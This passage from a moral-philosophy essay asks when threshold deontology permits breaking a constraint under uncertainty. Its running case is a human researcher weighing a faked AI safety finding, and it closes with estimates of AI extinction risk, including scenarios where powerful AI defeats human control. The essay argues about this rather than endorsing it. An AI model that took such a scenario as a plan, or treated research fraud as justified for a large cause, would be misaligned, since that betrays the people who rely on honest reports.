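On the expected-harm reading, a constraint against killing gives way when

Δp × N ≥ k × V,

where N is the number of lives at stake and V is the expected number of innocent people the act would kill. The right-hand side already contains the p × W rule, because a 6% chance of killing someone adds 0.06 to V. The left-hand side treats a doubtful benefit in the same way. In Device, N is a million and V is 1, so you may kill the bystander if Δp is at least one in 1,000. You can apply this rule without knowing the outcome, provided that you have a reasonable estimate of Δp.

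Ann was lucky but now turns out to have acted wrongly, because the expected number of lives she would save was 100, a tenth of the threshold. Ben acted rightly and was unlucky, though he still infringed the constraint.

The expected-harm reading becomes harder to accept as the number of people at risk grows. If the device threatens a million people, this reading permits killing the bystander for a 1% chance of success, because the expected number of lives saved is 10,000. Yet about 99 of every hundred people who kill on such a chance will kill someone without saving anyone. If the device threatened all eight billion people, a threshold of 1,000 expected lives would permit the killing for a chance as small as one in eight million. Threshold deontologists introduced their exception for someone who must kill to save a city, and many of them would be unhappy if it also covered someone who kills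 to improve humanity's chances by one part in eight million.

The probability-floor reading suits people who think that nobody should die for a small chance of success. It keeps the inequality and adds the condition that Δp must be at least some minimum, f. Nagel's demand for an "extremely certain" case would put f close to 1. Governments commonly use much lower cut-offs. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes rules in US risk regulation under which officials' decisions depend partly on whether the probability of some outcome is above a low threshold. Disregarding a remote hazard is much less serious than killing a bystander, so a threshold deontologist could reasonably want a higher floor than a regulator does.

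If the floor f is 10%, you may kill the bystander on a 50% chance but not on a 1% chance, and luck makes no difference to whether you acted rightly. But you may also kill for a 10% chance of saving 10,000 people, which is 1,000 expected lives, and not for a 9.9% chance of saving eight billion, which is 792 million. This is the same kind of mistake as in War Options, where a slightly higher risk to one man outranked the certain deaths of a million. Lowering the floor just moves the problem to a different pair of cases.

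On the size-of-threat reading, you may break a constraint whenever a catastrophe threatens, however little the act changes its odds. This is the easiest reading to apply, because you only need to know that the danger is real. It treats lucky and unlucky agents alike, but it also ignores how likely a plan is to work. It would permit killing the bystander even if that lowered the chance of the explosion by only one in a billion, saving an expected 0.001 lives.

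The result is worse for a danger that lasts for years. As long as AI might cause extinction, eight billion lives are at risk no matter what anyone is doing, including the surgeon in Transplant. A defender could require the act to aim at averting the catastrophe, but that would exclude very little, since the surgeon could claim to meet this requirement if one of his five patients worked on AI safety.

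A more careful defender could say that once a catastrophe threatens, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. That would fit Alexander's remark that consequentialist principles override deontological ones at the threshold. This view rules out killing a person to save a thousandth of one, but it also reduces k from 1,000 to 1 for as long as the threat lasts, so the surgeon may again kill one patient to save five. To forbid that, we have to ask how much his act would reduce the threat, which means going back to Δp.

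This table shows when each reading allows the act, taking the harm threshold for the lie to be 100 lives:

| Reading | Device, 50% chance | Device, 1% chance | Device, 1 in 10,000 | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Only if it would work | Only if it would work | Only if it would work | Only if it would avert extinction |
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probability floor of 10% | Yes | No | No | No |
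| Size of the threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The actual-harm reading can't guide the researcher, and the size-of-threat reading is too permissive to take seriously. What she may do therefore depends on whether a threshold should count only expected lives or also require a minimum chance of success. If only expected lives count, a lie with a threshold of 100 lives needs a Δp of just one in 80 million. If the threshold also requires a minimum chance of success, and that minimum is above one in a million, she may not publish.

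### Ratios and differences

The inequality for expected harm compares lives saved with lives taken by a ratio. One could subtract instead. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, define both kinds of threshold, first for certain outcomes and then for uncertain ones, where expected numbers of lives replace actual numbers. In the notation used here, an act passes a ratio threshold if

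(Δp × N) / V ≥ k,

and it passes a difference threshold if

(Δp × N) − V ≥ d.

If the ratio threshold k is 1,000 and the difference threshold d is 999, both require saving an expected 1,000 lives to justify killing one person for certain. They disagree in nearly all other cases. Killing a hundred people, for example, would require saving 100,000 under the ratio threshold but only 1,099 under the difference threshold. The difference threshold requires saving only one more life for each killing after the first, which is roughly what a consequentialist would say.

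Small risks create the opposite problem. If an act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, an expected saving of a thousandth of a life would justify it under the ratio threshold, but the difference threshold would still require an expected saving of just over 999 lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives driving a friend to the airport as an obviously permissible act that carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. With a fixed difference threshold, a supposedly moderate theory would forbid the trip unless you expected it to save about a thousand people, which is the paralysis absolutists were trying to escape.

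A difference threshold also has its own agglomeration problem. Suppose killing one person would save 600, and the difference of 599 falls short of the threshold, so you may not do it. If you could do this twice, with different people each time, the combined difference would be 1,200 − 2 = 1,198. If that meets the threshold, you may kill both victims, although you may not kill either alone. Ratios avoid this problem because the two acts together still save 600 people per victim. Experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that ordinary moral judgement follows the ratio too.

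Neither formula fits the researcher's lie, because it is not expected to kill anyone. V is therefore zero, and the ratio is undefined. Multiplying both sides by V doesn't help, because k × V is then zero and any expected benefit would justify any harmless lie. The difference threshold allows her lie, since 8,000 is more than 999, but it would forbid a harmless lie that was certain to save 998 people, which makes lying almost as hard to justify as killing. It is better to use the separate harm threshold for lies, W, and ask whether Δp × N ≥ W. For a killing, W is k lives per victim. For the false report, we have been supposing that W is 100, and the expected saving of 8,000 lives is eighty times that.

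### What threshold theorists say about probability

Philosophers who defend thresholds have said little about which reading they intend. Ryazanov and colleagues observe that these philosophers often rely on cases where the only alternative to breaking the constraint is a catastrophe, and name Thomson and Samantha Brennan as possible exceptions. They add that it is not obvious what a threshold deontologist should think about a very large but improbable benefit. Spector (2016), in *Decisional Nonconsequentialism and the Risk Sensitivity of Obligation*, complains more generally that much nonconsequentialist ethics assumes people know everything relevant about their options. He rejects probability thresholds, which he takes to be the standard nonconsequentialist way of handling risk. He wants to replace them with a notion of "expectational obligation" that would serve the purpose expected utility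 serves for consequentialists.

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina come closer to a formula in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, which proposes using mathematical threshold functions to determine when an act or a legal rule may infringe a constraint. When they apply the method to counter-terrorism, they discuss the probability of an attack, which is a different quantity from Δp. An attack can be very likely even when nothing done to a suspect would prevent it. Similarly, the researcher could be right that AI is very dangerous but quite wrong about what her paper would do.

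When philosophers do discuss probability, they often focus on the risk of breaking a constraint. Portmore, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that any limit on that risk looks arbitrary. In *What to Do in a World Full of Risks*, Alexander (2020) lists this risk as one of three problems and calls the role of probabilities "far too neglected in moral philosophy". Another of his three problems is preemptive action, which is action taken to avert a feared outcome. That fairly describes what the researcher has in mind.

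### Lazar's case for multiplying

Lazar has gone further than most deontologists in working out a theory of choice under risk, and he favours expected values. His theory rests on two claims. One, which he calls Ranking, is that we can compare the reasons for and against an act, at least roughly. A deontologist might object that a lie and a human life are too different to compare. Lazar replies by supposing that an innocent life and the natural beauty of a national park are incomparable. Then we could not even compare the park with a 1% chance of killing someone, because if we could, we could raise the chance step by step until we had compared the park with the killing itself. Almost any act has some tiny chance of killing someone, so we could compare almost nothing.

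The other claim, Linear Discounting, is that the weight of a possible outcome falls in proportion to its probability. For the researcher, only the size of the change in probability then matters. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9999% counts for as much as lowering it from one in a million to zero. Many people would feel that the second is worth more, since it removes the danger altogether. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, who defended a similar principle in 1991, found it incredible that the starting point could matter. Lazar agrees with their conclusion but thinks they mostly asserted it without arguing for it.

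He argues partly that a theory with special cut-offs gives different answers depending on how finely one divides up the possibilities. He also argues that probabilities represent evidence and utilities represent what matters, so anyone who wants to give a low chance less than proportional weight should explain why. They might say that estimates of low chances are unreliable, which is a reason about evidence. Or they might say that killing somebody for a small chance of success shows contempt for him. That is a reason about how bad the killing is, so they should give the wrong more weight. Lazar thinks, for example, that killing an innocent person in war is a worse wrong the more likely it was, when the soldier fired, that the victim was innocent.

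Someone who likes probability floors could take this advice and let k rise as the chance of success falls. For example, k might be 1,000 for a killing that is certain to work and 20,000 for one with a 1% chance of working. The 10,000 expected lives in Device with a 1% chance would then be too few to justify the killing. This avoids the sudden jump at the floor but gives up the floor's absolute protection, because enough people in danger will outweigh any finite k. If the device threatened everyone on Earth, a 1% chance of stopping it would save an expected 80 million lives.

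It also departs from orthodox expected utility theory, in which an outcome's value does not depend on how probable it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why a deontologist may accept this. If someone recklessly endangers you and you escape unhurt by luck, he has arguably still wronged you, so his act is not equivalent to one that carried no risk.

Lazar also departs from orthodox theory's requirement to choose the option with the highest expected utility, and this departure matters more for the researcher. He thinks the requirement conflicts with common judgements about trolley cases. You may divert a trolley from ten people onto two. If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son from one instead of saving ten strangers from the other. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley onto two people. These judgements are inconsistent on a single scale,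 because if saving ten outranks sparing two, and saving your son outranks saving ten, then saving your son should outrank sparing two. He concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason can help to justify an act, making it permissible, without helping to require it.

He offers two rules that allow for this. Under COST, you may always choose the act with the best expected value, counting the wrong the act involves. You may choose a worse act only if every better one would either demand an unreasonable sacrifice from you or be better only because of what you would gain from it. With our numbers, publishing the false report is better than telling the truth by 8,000 − 100 = 7,900 lives. The researcher may therefore tell the truth only if lying would demand too great a sacrifice from her. Exposure would probably end her career, but few people think that a career is too much to give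 up for 7,900 lives, so under COST she seems to have a *duty* to lie.

His more general rule, RJ, gives her more freedom. Under RJ, an act is permissible if the reasons in its favour outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with each weighted by probability. The lie passes this test too, but whether she must tell it depends on whether a chance of saving lives requires her to act or only justifies it. Lazar mentions the view that one may turn a trolley to save five people but doesn't have to, and someone who holds it could likewise say that she may tell the lie but doesn't have to.

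A duty to fake research for a one-in-a-million chance is an awkward result for a theory meant for deontologists. Deontologists could avoid it by weighting the lie at more than 8,000 lives, but that would make lying worse than killing when k is 1,000. Being cautious wouldn't help either. Lazar suspects that we should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad, and here the worst case is extinction, which the lie would make less likely.

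### Tenenbaum's case against multiplying

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists have no good reason to multiply harms and benefits by their probabilities. He accepts that risk matters. In one of his cases, a truck driver could take a short cut across farmland where local children play, but he would be unable to see them. He may not do this just to sell his wheat, and the presence of more children than usual would not help to justify it. If he is carrying food to a famine and the children are almost certainly elsewhere, he ought to take the short cut, and he would have no less reason to do so if the food were even more likely to arrive too late by road. These judgements show that more risk never makes a dangerous act easier to justify and that a better chance of doing good never makes a helpful act harder to justify, but they do not show that anyone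 should multiply.

Multiplying value by probability makes sense for consequentialists because they want as much of something valuable as possible. Deontologists of the kind Tenenbaum defends don't follow their rules in order to promote anything. Suppose, as in his example, that lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect. Deontologists need not accept that an act that might turn out to be a lie expresses disrespect in proportion to its probability of being one.

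Tenenbaum also thinks that multiplying gives small differences too much importance. Suppose you could shoot an attacker, but a bystander is running into the line of fire and you would very probably hit her, so shooting is impermissible. Aiming a millimetre further away from her would lower the risk slightly, but he finds it plausible that such a tiny change could not by itself make the shot permissible. If the verdict depends on a product, a tiny change must do so at some point. An obvious objection is that enough of these changes would turn a deadly risk into a trivial one. He replies that the boundary is vague and that there are several ways to block this sort of argument, though all of them have drawbacks.

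In another case, three people are drowning in each of two bays, and you have a 98% chance of reaching one group in time and a 97% chance of reaching the other. Tenenbaum thinks you may flip a coin to give both groups a fair chance, even with twenty people in each bay. If so, people need not always act on a small difference in probability, and the researcher would make a difference far smaller than one percentage point. But the number of people also matters. With four billion in each bay, choosing the better chance would save 40 million more lives in expectation, and flipping a coin would be very hard to defend.

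On Tenenbaum's own view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and what you know determines which acts you can do intentionally. Suppose you promised your wife to buy something and, through no fault of your own, have forgotten what it was. Yogurt is the most likely answer, but still not very likely. Tenenbaum denies that you ought to buy yogurt in order to maximise "expected promise keeping". You cannot intentionally keep a promise when you don't know what you promised, so the duty no longer applies, although you may owe your wife an apology. On this view, your uncertainty changes which acts are open to you, whereas an expected-value theorist would say it changes the odds attached to the same acts.

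Risky acts need their own rules. Tenenbaum suggests, for example, that one ought not to kill, that one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and that one may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. He doubts that these categories correspond to ranges of probability. He says he is such a bad shot that a man might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than as a target of his gun. Shooting at the man would still count as endangering him, while giving him a lift would not.

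The researcher knows that she would be lying, so the rule against lying applies to her in full. She does not know that she would avert extinction, so she cannot intentionally avert it. At most, she can lie in the hope of averting it. Tenenbaum makes the same point about lotteries, which people can enter in the hope of winning but cannot intentionally win. If the exception to the rule permits lying *to avert a catastrophe*, it does not cover the researcher, though it does cover someone who knows that a lie will send a murderer away from the door. This gives deontologists a reason for something like Nagel's demand for certainty without making them choose a numerical threshold.

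As it stands, the argument excludes too much. Even with a 99% chance of success, Ben may not have known that killing the bystander would save the city, in which case he too was only acting in hope. Tenenbaum can allow for rescues that might fail. He suggests that one might endanger people in a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, who could presumably still get away. But then threshold deontologists need a further rule about lying for a very small chance of an enormous good, and his framework does not settle what it should be.

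The researcher could also reply that, if her estimate is sound, she knows that publishing would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that lowering a chance is something a person can do intentionally. The question is then whether this is a trivial good or a very significant one. Tenenbaum does not judge risks person by person, so the good is not trivial merely because each person's risk of dying would fall by only one in a million. He thinks you obviously may not drive to a shop if doing so would release a virus almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world, even though each individual's risk would be about one in seven billion. Similarly, a company that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million to increase its profits would be doing something very serious. Deontologists think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, so they can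 give less weight to lowering the chance by the same amount, but they can hardly call it trivial.

Lazar grants that all-out beliefs might guide us as well as probabilities do, and claims only that it is defensible to base a theory on the most widely used guide. That is enough to justify his project, but it leaves deontologists free to refuse to multiply harms by their probabilities. Tenenbaum admits that an ingenious enough person could find a formula to match almost any set of deontological verdicts, but he objects that the more complicated the formula becomes, the less likely it is to explain why the acts are wrong. This objection applies to a k that rises as the chance of success falls, but not to a plain comparison of 8,000 lives with 100.

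On Tenenbaum's view, high stakes can also count against the researcher. He describes a man who charges children to pet his llama and knows that it does not spit. The man then learns that one girl has an allergy so severe that llama spit would leave her in agony for life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but Tenenbaum thinks the man may no longer *know* that it won't spit, so he should not let her near it. By the same reasoning, with everyone's life at stake, the researcher would need much better evidence than usual to know that her lie would lower the chance of extinction rather than raise it.

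## How people judge uncertain killing and uncertain rescue

Lazar and Tenenbaum both argue from judgements about particular cases, but the judgements are mostly their own. Ryazanov and colleagues, a team of philosophers and psychologists, put similar cases to about 1,600 members of the public. In some cases it was uncertain whether an act would kill anyone, and in others whether anyone needed saving. The participants treated uncertain killings much as the p × W rule does, but not uncertain rescues.

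### Ratios and net gains

In Study 1, a man called Harry can save people from a terrorist attack. In three versions of the story, his plan works only if one or more bystanders die. Each of 110 participants read one version and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that Harry should or should not go ahead. If we count any rating above zero as support, 27% supported killing 99 people to save 100, 48% supported killing one to save two, and 80% supported killing one to save 100. In a fourth version, the plan was certain to save two people and had only a 2% chance of killing a bystander. That is also 100 people saved per expected death, and 81% supported the plan.

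A consequentialist would approve of all four plans, since each saves more people than it kills, and an absolutist would reject at least the three certain killings. The participants as a group did neither, and they set their thresholds far lower than philosophers do. If k is 1,000, Harry may not kill one person to save a hundred, but four in five participants thought he should.

Studies 2a and 2b kept the ratio at two lives saved for each life taken and varied the net gain. In Study 2a, 135 participants read about Harry killing one to save two, ten to save twenty, or a hundred to save two hundred. Support was 49%, 48% and 59%, and the differences could easily be chance. Study 2b used the same numbers in a more detailed story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. Among 129 participants, support stayed between 77%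 and 80%. These studies could have detected only a fairly large effect, but any effect of the net gain must be much smaller than the effect of the ratio.

Changing the story from Harry's to Bob's raised support far more than multiplying the net gain by a hundred did. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to act in concrete cases than in abstract ones. But Harry needs the bystander to die, whereas the people in the field die as a side effect of Bob's act. According to the doctrine of double effect, this makes Bob's act easier to justify. Studies 3 and 4 both use Bob's missile. The AI safety researcher is more like Harry, because her plan works only if people believe something false.

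### Doubtful killings and doubtful rescues

In Study 3, Bob's rocket is certain to save the people in the house but may not kill anyone in the field. As the chance of killing falls, the number of people in the field rises, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. For example, one group judged a case where the rocket was certain to kill one person, and another judged a case where it had a 1% chance of killing a hundred. The rocket saved five people in both cases.

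Study 4 reverses this. The rocket is certain to kill, but the missile may miss the house. One group judged killing one person to save five who would certainly die, and another judged killing one to protect 500 people who had a 1% chance of dying. The studies had 616 and 603 participants, each of whom judged a single case. This is the percentage who thought Bob should fire, with "4 for 5" meaning four expected deaths for five expected rescues:

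| Probability | Killing uncertain, 4 for 5 | Killing uncertain, 1 for 2 | Killing uncertain, 1 for 5 | Rescue uncertain, 4 for 5 | Rescue uncertain, 1 for 2 | Rescue uncertain, 1 for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 87 | 93 |
| 50% | 68 | 74 | 90 | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| 20% | 81 | 67 | 91 | 66 | 62 | 70 |
| 10% | 71 | 69 | 81 | 51 | 62 | 67 |
| 1% | 78 | 80 | 92 | 27 | 50 | 44 |

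When the killing was uncertain, support depended on the ratio, and the probability made no detectable difference. The p × W rule predicts roughly this, since it gives a 1% chance of killing a hundred people the same weight as one certain killing. The result fits badly with a risk threshold, which would make the 1% chance much easier to justify.

Across the three ratios, support fell from 84% when the rescue was certain to 60% when it had a 10% chance of success and 40% when it had a 1% chance. Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people require about twice as much expected good to accept a given harm when the good is uncertain. At a 1% chance, people seem to require even more. Killing one person for a 1% chance of saving 500 has an expected number of lives saved per person killed four times that of killing four people to save five for certain, yet 44% supported the first and 72% the second.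 Each of these two percentages comes from only about forty people, but the gap is large.

This counts against trying to justify breaking a constraint by multiplying a slim chance by an enormous number of lives. On the expected-harm reading, only the product of the chance and the number of lives matters, yet most participants rejected the killing when the chance was 1%, even though the product was unchanged. They did not agree with Nagel either, since four in ten would have had Bob kill someone for a benefit that was 99% likely to be unnecessary.

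The results do not show that people use a probability floor. Support fell gradually, which would happen if each participant had a different floor, but also if nobody had a floor and everyone required a higher ratio as the chance of a rescue fell. Telling these apart would require showing each participant the same case at many probabilities and checking whether their support stopped suddenly.

### Why doubtful rescues lose support

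One possible explanation is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, but to prefer a gamble to a sure loss. If a rescue is a gain, the first tendency explains the result of Study 4. But if a killing is a loss, people should also have preferred a 1% chance of killing a hundred to the certain killing of one, and Study 3 found no such preference.

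Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues favour a moral explanation in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*. Many deontologists think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, and that people have some freedom to choose how they help others. On this view, nobody has a duty to spread chances of survival over as many people as possible, so it makes sense to prefer saving a few people for certain. Nelkin and colleagues add that an uncertain rescue only lowers the risk to people who might have survived anyway.

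This explanation seems incomplete. A stricter duty not to kill explains why k is greater than 1, but a fixed k would make certain and uncertain rescues equally hard to justify when the expected numbers are the same. If people are free to choose how they help, they are allowed to prefer certain rescues, but this doesn't explain why they do.

In Study 4, the experimenters kept the expected number of rescues constant by putting more people in the house whenever they lowered the probability. Participants may therefore have handled the probabilities well but failed to feel that 500 deaths are a hundred times as bad as five. This explanation is less flattering because, while a deontologist could defend giving less weight to a 1% chance, giving less weight to the five-hundredth victim is much harder to defend. The resulting error could be vast when eight billion people are at risk.

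People may also rely more on rules when outcomes are uncertain. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which participants were less willing to sacrifice someone when the story said that outcomes "might" happen than when it said they "will". It lists greater reliance on rules as one possible reason, alongside discounting the benefits and worrying more about losses. Someone who relies on rules in this way might oppose killing for a 50% chance of saving others as firmly as for a 1% chance.

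People do not seem to dislike uncertain rescues when nobody has to be killed. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked some participants about a captain who can either save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Others compared saving five for certain with a 10% chance of saving all 50. Participants could answer that the captain must choose the sure rescue, must choose the gamble, or may choose either. The first answer was the least popular, and the probability made no detectable difference. Only 98 people gave usable answers, because about half of Yeo's recruits failed an attention check. Still, this is some evidence that people in Study 4 objected to killing someone for the sake of a gamble, rather than to uncertain rescues in general. A deontologist who lets k rise as the chance of success falls could welcome that result.

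### From 1% to one in a million

In Study 4, the missile would probably miss the house, but if it was going to hit, Bob's rocket was sure to stop it. The AI safety researcher's lie, by contrast, will almost certainly fail to avert extinction even if extinction is coming. Perhaps people object to killing someone to prevent a disaster that probably won't happen, but would accept an attempt to stop a certain disaster even if it was unlikely to work.

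In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) had about 500 participants judge whether a character should kill one bystander to lower eight people's risk of death by 25 percentage points. For some participants, the risk fell from 25% to zero, so the eight would probably have lived without the killing. For others, it fell from 100% to 75%, so the eight would probably die even with it. Average confidence that the character should act was 0.35 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The experimenters found no significant difference across all four starting points. This fits Lazar's claim that only the size of the change matters. It also counts against the suggestion that people discount uncertain rescues because the victims might have survived anyway.

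Judgements about a 1% chance may not carry over to the researcher's lie. One per cent is 10,000 times her Δp, and the largest group in Study 4 had 500 people. No uncertain rescue in that study saved more than five expected lives for each life taken, whereas her lie would save 8,000 expected lives against a threshold we assumed to be 100.

Suppose we take the results at face value anyway, and say that going from certainty to a 1% chance divides the weight of each expected life by five. One in a million is three such steps down from certainty. If each step had the same effect, her 8,000 expected lives would count as

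8,000 / 5³ = 64,

and she could not publish. If the discount stopped growing at 1%, they would count as 1,600, and she could. With a factor of four at every step they would count as 125, which is barely enough. Answers about a 1% chance cannot tell us which of these calculations to use. Yeo describes judgements about far smaller chances of very large outcomes, such as 0.001%, as "as-yet-unstudied", and thinks that this is where it is most controversial to treat a gamble as no better or worse than a sure thing with the same expected value.

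### What the answers are evidence for

Participants reported how confident they were that someone "should" act. Yeo objects that a confident yes could mean that the act is required or only that it is permitted. The distinction matters to the researcher because Lazar's COST rule seems to require her to lie, while his RJ rule may only permit it.

The results also don't show that ordinary people are threshold deontologists. Ryazanov and colleagues claim only that the answers are consistent with that theory, and they grant that something else may have produced them. For example, each participant might count a killing as several times worse than an accidental death, add everything up, and choose the better total. Nelkin and colleagues reply that such weighing cannot explain the results, because the people to be saved would also be killed, and one killing is always less bad than two. That reply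 works for Harry's terrorists but not for Bob's missile, which someone fired by accident. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues more generally that reading ordinary people's answers to such dilemmas as utilitarian or deontological is misleading, since commonsense moral ideas explain them better.

Threshold deontology could be false even if every participant were convinced of it. Ryazanov and colleagues treat judgements about cases as evidence, which philosophers should weigh against the plausibility of general principles, revising where the two conflict. A defender of expected value therefore cannot dismiss Study 4 just because its participants departed from expected value. Whether such departures are mistakes is the question at issue, so the defender needs an independent reason to distrust the participants. Yeo makes a similar point about risk aversion.

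In the 2021 experiments, participants who compared two plans side by side had no clear preference between raising four bystanders' risk of death from zero to 95% and raising another four's from 95% to 100%, although the first plan adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. They also had no clear preference between killing one person to cut eight people's risk from 100% to 25% and killing one to cut it from 25% to zero, although the first saves six expected lives and the second saves two. Ryazanov and colleagues found this second result surprising. When separate groups each judged one of these two rescues, they did favour the one that saved more. If people can overlook a threefold difference in expected lives, their judgments are not a reliable guide to how much a one-in-a-million chance should count.

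The preference for certain rescues seems more stable. Nelkin and colleagues report that it persisted when people compared the options side by side, although the uncertain plan they describe, a 25% chance of saving four people, also has a lower expected value than the certain rescue of two. More thought might not remove the preference. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which participants had to think about their reasons. This made them more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to costs and benefits in only one. If that holds for uncertain rescues, thinking harder about Bob's missile could make people less willing to let him fire.

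## One person's effect on the odds of AI extinction

The experimenters told the people who judged Bob's missile how likely each rescue was. The AI safety researcher has to estimate Δp, the effect of her false finding on the odds of extinction, because nobody can tell her what it is. The figure of one in a million used so far is only a stipulation.

### From a paper to a probability

The obvious method is to split the estimate into factors and multiply them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction. Many decisions affect that chance, and the researcher has one of them in mind: whether a leading developer will delay a powerful new system for further testing. Suppose that a delay would remove 1% of the risk, and that her finding has a 1% chance of being enough to persuade the developer. Something else might have persuaded it anyway, such as an honest finding or a new regulation,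 so suppose there is only a 20% chance that nothing else would have done so. Then

Δp = 5% × 1% × 1% × 20% = 1/1,000,000.

The world's population is nearer 8.2 billion than eight billion, so this Δp is worth 8,200 expected lives.

Each factor is a guess, and the errors multiply. If all four guesses are three times too high, Δp is one in 81 million and the lie saves about 101 expected lives, which barely meets our assumed threshold of 100. If all four are three times too low, it saves more than 660,000. A factor of three is not a large error when estimating, for example, how likely my paper is to change a company's decision.

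The factors also depend on one another. AI is probably most dangerous if developers are reckless, and reckless developers are the least likely to delay a system because of a safety paper. So the researcher can't multiply a pessimist's estimate of extinction risk by an optimist's estimate of her influence. She has to estimate how likely her paper is to persuade the developer *if* the danger is real. Strictly, she should also repeat the calculation for every other decision the paper might affect, including any it would make worse.

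### How likely extinction is

Researchers have studied the first factor far more than the other three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5%, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a question on an online forum. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Even so, knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes.

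In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of a less extreme outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction would require a far worse catastrophe, so these experts' estimates of extinction should be lower.

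In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways we might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the optimist's.

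Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that either scientific barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk under 5%, you must also be at least 75% sure that humanity would survive extremely powerful AI. Many people who dismiss the danger have probably never asked themselves whether they are that sure.

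Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the argument fails to show that powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity, since nation-states also have conflicting goals and mostly don't destroy each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, but humans might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

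Dung thinks the method overestimates the risk because it overlooks ways of surviving that nobody has considered. For example, many dangerous AI systems might keep each other in check, just as humans have kept any one person from destroying everyone else. He recommends also adding up the probabilities of specific ways AI might destroy humanity. That will underestimate the risk, because it will miss some of those ways, so the true risk should lie between the two estimates. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. By analogy, they say, illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter probably cover most of the reasons a friend might miss your party. But we know those reasons from long experience, and we have no experience of surviving superhuman AI.

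Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. AI systems that share our goals might be the best tool for controlling other AI systems. If so, failing to build them also removes a main way of detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and the 6.25% rises to about 9.4%. If a ban also counts as a crude way of controlling dangerous systems, it rises to 10.4%. But if there is one unknown way of surviving, with a 50% chance of working, the risk falls to about 3.1%, and with four it falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably cannot justify any number, or even a range. The 0.39% figure assumes that each unknown way of surviving has a 50% chance of working, which is generous given that nobody can describe them.

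| Estimate | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Outcomes as bad as extinction | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy, over a few thousand years | 0.01% to 66%, but at least 5% in their own view |
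| Grossi, varying the 6.25% figure | Same as the row above | 0.39% to 10.4% |

The researcher cannot simply use any of these numbers as her first factor. Her 8,200 expected lives are those of people alive now, and if AI destroys humanity in the year 4000, it will kill none of them. People who lose their autonomy suffer something terrible, but they do not die. She needs the chance of extinction within the next several decades, which is lower than the chance of "doom" over millennia.

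With her other three factors fixed, a 0.01% chance of extinction would make the lie worth about 16 expected lives, and a 66% chance would make it worth about 108,000. Any figure between 2% and 10% would give between 3,280 and 16,400, well above the threshold of 100, so choosing a different moderate estimate of extinction risk wouldn't change whether her lie meets it. The answer depends much more on the other three factors, which nobody has surveyed.

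### What a career is worth

Some published work estimates how much one person's whole career lowers the risk. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a "microdoom" as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so averting one is a Δp of one in a million. The post offers three models, which it calls extremely naive, and assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

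The simplest model assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, and that each new person contributes equally. Each of the 9,650 new people would then lower the risk by about ten in a million. The second model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no field, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount, so early recruits matter most. On this model, the next person to join lowers the risk by about 49 in a million. That figure depends heavily on the current size of the field, and would be about five in a million if 3,500 people were already in it.

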